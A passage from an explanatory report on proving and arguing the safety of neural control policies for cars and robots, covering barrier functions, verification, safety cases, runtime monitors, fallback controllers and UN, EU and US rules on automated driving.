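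If the values are badly chosen, the formula can require commands that the machine can't carry out. With p₁ = p₂ = 4 and the same 3-metre margin, it allows a starting speed of 12 metres per second but then requires braking at 48 m/s², which a real car can't do. Engineers must therefore also prove that the required commands stay within the machine's limits.

### Training the policy with its barrier

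A fixed barrier can make a policy too cautious. In *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022) note that valid barriers are hard to construct for complicated constraints, but that one can usually find a cautious barrier that covers only part of the safe region. They train a network to enlarge the part covered.

*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) puts the barrier inside the policy as its last layer. Earlier layers output a preferred command and positive values for *p*. The last layer finds the command that satisfies the barrier and the machine's command limits and is closest to the preferred one. Training passes gradients through this calculation, so the policy learns how cautious to be in different situations.

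In a simulated traffic merge, each car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one ahead. The barrier limits its acceleration *u*:

1.8u ≤ speed of car ahead − own speed + p · margin

The paper prints the two speeds in the opposite order, which would let a faster car accelerate harder. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind one travelling at 18 m/s, requires a gap of 36 metres, so the margin is 4 metres. With p = 1, the car may accelerate at up to 1.1 m/s². With p = 0.2, it must brake at at least 0.7 m/s².

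Xiao and colleagues trained ten versions of BarrierNet on each of two sets of demonstrations. When the demonstrations kept cars exactly at the safety limit, BarrierNet sometimes went slightly past it, because its layer corrects commands only at intervals and the car keeps moving between corrections. All ten versions trained on demonstrations that left some room stayed safe. Networks without a barrier sometimes exceeded the limit with both sets.

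In another simulation, a wheeled robot trained with an obstacle 6 metres in radius also avoided larger ones. This is evidence that the barrier adapts, but the constraint included the obstacle's exact position and size. The main theorem also assumes known equations of motion, and the number of safety constraints is fixed before training, and both conditions are hard to meet at a busy junction.

The methods differ greatly in what engineers must know and how much computing they need:

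| Method | What engineers must know | Largest system | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| REN | A linear model of the machine, for stable control | 118,000 parameters for prediction; 500 neurons for control | About as many training passes as an LSTM |
| Gershgorin loss | Only the network, because the proof leaves out the machine | 32 memory neurons | Eigenvalue checks during training |
| GoTube | Equations for the network and the machine | 16 state variables over 2 seconds | Up to several hours |
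| Network verification | The network, the input range and the condition | 138 million parameters attempted | At most 6 hours per set of tasks in the 2025 competition |
| BarrierNet | Equations of motion and the true safety margin | Simulated robot with 6 state variables | Less than 0.01 seconds per command in the merging test |

A barrier is the most practical of these methods for a robot that can measure distances reliably, because it doesn't require a proof about the rest of the policy. It can also reduce the need for a separate fallback controller, but it can't replace one that handles sensor failures.

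### Why "does not hit a cyclist" is hard to prove

A verifier needs a mathematical description of both the inputs and the forbidden outcome. For a policy that uses camera images, the inputs might be all images that show a cyclist ahead. No formula defines that set, because cyclists differ in clothing, posture and distance, and may be half hidden behind a van.

The usual substitute is a recorded image with a small permitted change to each pixel. One competition task allowed each colour value to change by 1 level out of 255. This covers slight sensor noise, but moving the cyclist sideways by a few pixels changes many values by much more than that. Even this limited task required simplified networks. The two image transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and correctly classified only 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary images.

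"Hit" is difficult too, because a collision depends on a series of commands and on what the cyclist does. In the barrier example, if a cyclist approaches at 2 metres per second, the robot is left with only 1 of the permitted 3. A proof therefore needs a limit on the cyclist's speed as well as the robot's.

Another approach replaces the camera with a trained image generator. In one task from the 2025 competition, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator creates the controller's input image from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then search ranges of these four numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

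In a related task, the verifier had to prove that, for images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, a network's estimate stayed close to that distance. Such a proof could provide the error limit that a barrier needs, but only for images the generator can produce. For example, the proof doesn't cover a cyclist carrying a ladder if the generator can't produce one.

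## Making the safety case for deployment

A *safety case* is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It consists of claims, the evidence for each one, and the reasoning that connects them. Proofs, closed-loop tests and neuron-by-neuron inspection support different claims, so writing the argument down makes it easier to see which claims have little evidence.

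### A case for the lane-keeping controller

The team first has to define the conditions under which the policy may drive, which regulators call the *operational design domain*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, lists restrictions on environment, geography, time of day and road characteristics as examples. For Hasani's 19-neuron controller, a modest domain would be the private test track in dry daylight, at 16 km/h, with a safety driver.

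Suppose the main claim is that the car leaves the road less than once per 1,000 kilometres in that domain, and that the safety driver catches the departures that remain. It depends on several smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Weakness | What would withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drives itself only within its limits | Speed limiter, fixed route, weather check before each run | Rain or low sun can arrive in the middle of a lap | One automated run outside the limits |
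| The policy stays on the road | Laps on the real track, with and without image noise | Very few laps, apparently with one trained version | More departures than the target allows |
| The policy doesn't depend on irrelevant scenery | Holding neurons fixed and editing images | Existing plots and saliency maps only suggest what matters | An edit to the roadside that changes the steering by more than an agreed amount |
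| Every command is one the car can carry out | Bounds on the neurons and a cap on curvature | A bounded command can still lead off the road | Any change to the code without a new check |
| The safety driver can correct a wrong command | Takeover trials with faults the driver doesn't expect | Drivers become less alert when the car drives well | A takeover that comes too late |

The speed limit belongs in the argument because the takeover claim depends on it. If the policy suddenly commands a curvature that is wrong by 0.005 per metre, a car 85 centimetres from the line crosses it after 18 metres. The driver has about four seconds to react at 16 km/h, but only 0.6 seconds at 108 km/h.

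The second claim is the weakest. If a policy completes *n* laps without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* per lap that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Each of Hasani's networks drove five laps with normal images. Even five perfect laps would be compatible with a failure rate of 45 per cent per lap.

### Where inspection can't replace driving

For rare failures, the formula reduces to a simple rule. To show that failures happen less than once per 1,000 kilometres, the car has to drive about 3,000 kilometres without one. At 16 km/h that takes about 188 hours, or nearly five 40-hour weeks. A small team can manage this, but retraining the network weakens the evidence gathered with the earlier version.

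Public roads are much harder. Suppose careful human drivers cause one death per 100 million kilometres (a round number for illustration). Showing with the same confidence that a policy is no worse would take 300 million kilometres without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need almost seven years, and the developers would certainly want to change the software before then. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that updates not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules.)

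Inspecting a network's neurons can't establish its failure rate, but it can make test drives more informative. An engineer who finds that the steering depends on the grass verge can test the car where the verge looks different, instead of repeating similar laps. After a repair, the engineer can also check whether the steering still depends on the verge, which is better evidence that the repair worked than one good run.

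Simulation can supply many more kilometres, but only if the simulator resembles the road in the respects that matter. Changes that UNECE's *ADS* (2026) proposed to the draft global rules would make manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) adds that manufacturers may tune a system to known test scenarios, and recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising them. (The ITF, or International Transport Forum, is an intergovernmental think tank.)

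The ITF also warns against relying on simple comparisons with human drivers. If an automated fleet reduces occupant deaths from 10 to 5 but increases cyclist deaths from 2 to 4, total deaths fall from 12 to 9. Most people would still want to know about the increase in cyclist deaths before approving the fleet. A safety case should therefore give the risk for each group of road users, on comparable roads.

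### Detecting unfamiliar input

Written limits help only if the car can detect when it has left them. A *runtime monitor* is software that checks the policy's inputs or internal activity during driving and raises an alarm when they look unlike those seen in training.

A simple monitor for the lane-keeping controller could use the perception head's 32 numbers. The engineer records the average and standard deviation of each number over the training images. For a new image, the monitor calculates how many standard deviations each number is from its average, squares these values, and takes their mean. The result is about 1 for ordinary images. If glare pushes four of the 32 numbers to six standard deviations from their averages while the rest stay typical, the result rises to 5.4. A more thorough version, based on the Mahalanobis distance, also detects when two numbers that normally rise together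 no longer do.

The engineer then has to choose a threshold. If one ordinary image in a thousand exceeds it, a camera that takes 30 images a second causes 108 false alarms an hour. Requiring five such images in a row removes many of them but delays the alarm by a sixth of a second, in which the car travels 75 centimetres at 16 km/h and 5 metres at 108 km/h. Successive images are very similar, so the engineer should measure the remaining false alarms on recorded drives rather than calculate them as if each image were independent.

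The state of a liquid time-constant (LTC) neuron can't leave its theoretical range, so an alarm set at the limits of that range would never go off. A useful alarm has to detect when the state leaves the narrower range it covered in normal driving, or when neurons' states combine in an unusual way.

This monitor also misses anything the perception head doesn't respond to. If the head misses a fallen branch, the 32 numbers look normal. A second monitor can check the image itself, for example with a network trained to compress and redraw ordinary road images. The network usually redraws unfamiliar scenes badly, and a large difference from the original triggers the alarm. Such networks sometimes redraw unfamiliar objects well, so the engineer should test both monitors on conditions that weren't used to set their thresholds.

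Unfamiliar input isn't always dangerous. The CfC drone flew about as well on the campus lawn as in its training wood, and a strict monitor might have stopped it there unnecessarily. More seriously, such a monitor won't detect a mistake the policy makes on a familiar image.

### Switching to a simpler controller

After an alarm, something else has to control the car. In the common *simplex architecture*, a complex policy drives until a monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. The EU rules define a *minimal risk manoeuvre* as one that minimises risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition.

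The simplest fallback keeps the steering fixed and applies the brakes. At 16 km/h, braking at 2 m/s² stops the test car in 5 metres, or 5.75 metres including the monitor's delay. If the car goes straight on where the road bends with a radius of 50 metres, it stops 33 centimetres off course. On a motorway at 108 km/h, the same manoeuvre takes 230 metres, and on a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre the car would stop 26 metres off course.

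A fast vehicle therefore needs a fallback that can still detect the road. The small steering tree from an earlier section would be easy to check, but it needs the car's offset and heading. If it gets them from the perception head that caused the alarm, both controllers may fail together. A separate sensor and separate software are safer, though heavy rain can affect both sensors. UNECE's proposed changes to the global rules mention redundancy and diversity of systems among possible responses to a failure.

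The monitor must switch to the fallback while recovery is still possible. If the fallback can recover from no more than 60 centimetres off centre, switching at 80 is too late. A barrier function's safety margin can serve as a trigger. Once the fallback takes over, it should normally keep control until the car has stopped, because switching back and forth can make the steering unstable.

The system should log every switch to the fallback, and engineers should read the log, because a fallback that works well can make a bad policy look good. In the CW-Net trial, emergency braking concealed the planner's failure to account for cyclists.

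### Monitoring and investigation after release

After release, a team needs ways to find out when the evidence behind the approval no longer holds. Crashes are a slow signal because they are rare. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory documents, describes a European Commission presentation from October 2026 on earlier warning signs. On a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. Time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, scored 0.832. Both measures are useful, but neither can be used to detect a lone car drifting off the road. For the lane-keeping controller, the smallest distance to the road's edge on each lap and the number of takeovers are better measures.

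The ITF recommends that authorities require reports of safety-relevant incidents, including disengagements during tests, along with the distance driven and the conditions. Authorities need the distance to judge whether ten disengagements in a month are an improvement.

Transparency helps most after something has gone wrong. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises recommendations for the data recorder in automated vehicles. The recorder would log events such as fallback responses and departures from the operating limits, along with vehicle movement and sensor information around a collision. The summary doesn't mention the activity of individual neurons, so a team that wants it should plan to record it. Storing the 19 neurons and their 32 inputs at every image, with four bytes per number, takes 22 megabytes an hour, compared with about 5 gigabytes for the uncompressed images. Investigators need both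 records, because the neurons can show which input changed the steering but not what on the road changed that input. With one recorded hidden state, the later images and the exact software version, they can also rerun the drive and test whether removing a shadow would have prevented the crash.

### What the UN rules require

The UN adopted its first rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains matching technical requirements for a wider group that includes the United States and China, but each country decides whether to put them into national law.

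Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object by then. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the number of members at 62, so 13 objections would stop it. The June vote was unanimous among those who took part, so the regulation will probably take effect in January 2027.

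Both versions cover systems that perform the whole driving task within their operating limits. Hasani's controller only steers, under supervision, so it would count as driver assistance. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers of automated systems must show in a safety case that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They also need a safety management system, a process for monitoring vehicles in use, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

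The UN rules on automated driving don't require an interpretable model. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes them as technology-neutral and performance-based. According to a session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer can therefore submit a large black-box network if the evidence is good enough. An interpretable model may make the safety case easier to write, but it doesn't exempt the manufacturer from testing.

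In October 2026 Japan proposed a review of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan was concerned about limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. It suggested considering specific requirements for such systems. Later that month the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's organisational processes instead, without AI-specific product tests. Japan's proposal would give transparent policies a clearer regulatory advantage, but neither proposal is law.

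### European and American law, and voluntary standards

In the EU, manufacturers can apply for approval of driverless vehicles for predefined areas, fixed routes and automated parking. The application form in the 2022 regulation has entries for the operating limits, an outline of the software architecture, how the system's logic is determined, and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. A manufacturer could complete those entries for a neural network without explaining what any individual neuron does. Member states also keep the right to regulate these vehicles in traffic, so approval alone doesn't determine where they may drive.

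Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles, but the Commission must take them into account in future vehicle rules. Under these requirements, systems must be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, which doesn't necessarily call for a readable model. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. For a car maker, the vehicle rules matter more than either date. Robots not covered by vehicle type approval need a separate legal check.

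The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Its road safety regulator, NHTSA, is instead updating voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. Comments are open until July 2027. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for views on the draft UN rules, including possible conflicts with existing vehicle standards. Endorsing the UN rules doesn't by itself change American law.

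Voluntary standards give more engineering detail. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, and ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles, including training data, testing and monitoring. Neither requires a particular kind of model. Machine learning guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is relevant to aircraft and some drones. It goes further on explanations, with objectives for those given to users during operation and to engineers and investigators afterwards, but it doesn't restrict developers to inherently readable networks.

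The ITF recommends that authorities "ensure that AI remains explainable" and that designers make it possible to explain how specific inputs lead to specific decisions. This is close to the idea of a faithful explanation, but the recommendation has no legal force.

### Where liquid networks are in use

The networks' own developers ran the car and drone trials described in earlier sections as research, not as commercial services. The trials show that small liquid networks can run on real machines, but they covered far less distance than a safety case for public roads needs. Anyone can build such a controller with the ncps package, and a company could use one without disclosing it.

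Liquid AI, which Hasani, Lechner and two colleagues founded in 2023, is the company most closely associated with the name. Its main products are now general-purpose AI models. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) announced a language model with 24 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active for each piece of text. The full model has more than 20 million times as many parameters as the control part of the lane-keeping network.

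Liquid AI describes the architecture as a hybrid of gated short convolutions and grouped-query attention. The convolutions combine each piece of text with a few neighbouring ones, using gates that depend on the input. Attention draws on relevant text from further back. The CfC also has such gates, but this design doesn't use the CfC formula or the LTC differential equation. The model has no neuron time constants or reversal potentials for an engineer to read.

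The company reports, from its own measurements, that the model produces 184 tokens (short pieces of text) a second on an Apple M5 Max chip. It also reports that the model beats a larger competitor on several tests of software agents but trails it on a coding test, with 51 per cent against 66. None of these measurements involves driving or controlling a robot, so they can't serve as evidence in a safety case for a liquid controller. Likewise, the 2020 road test is not evidence of how well this language model works.
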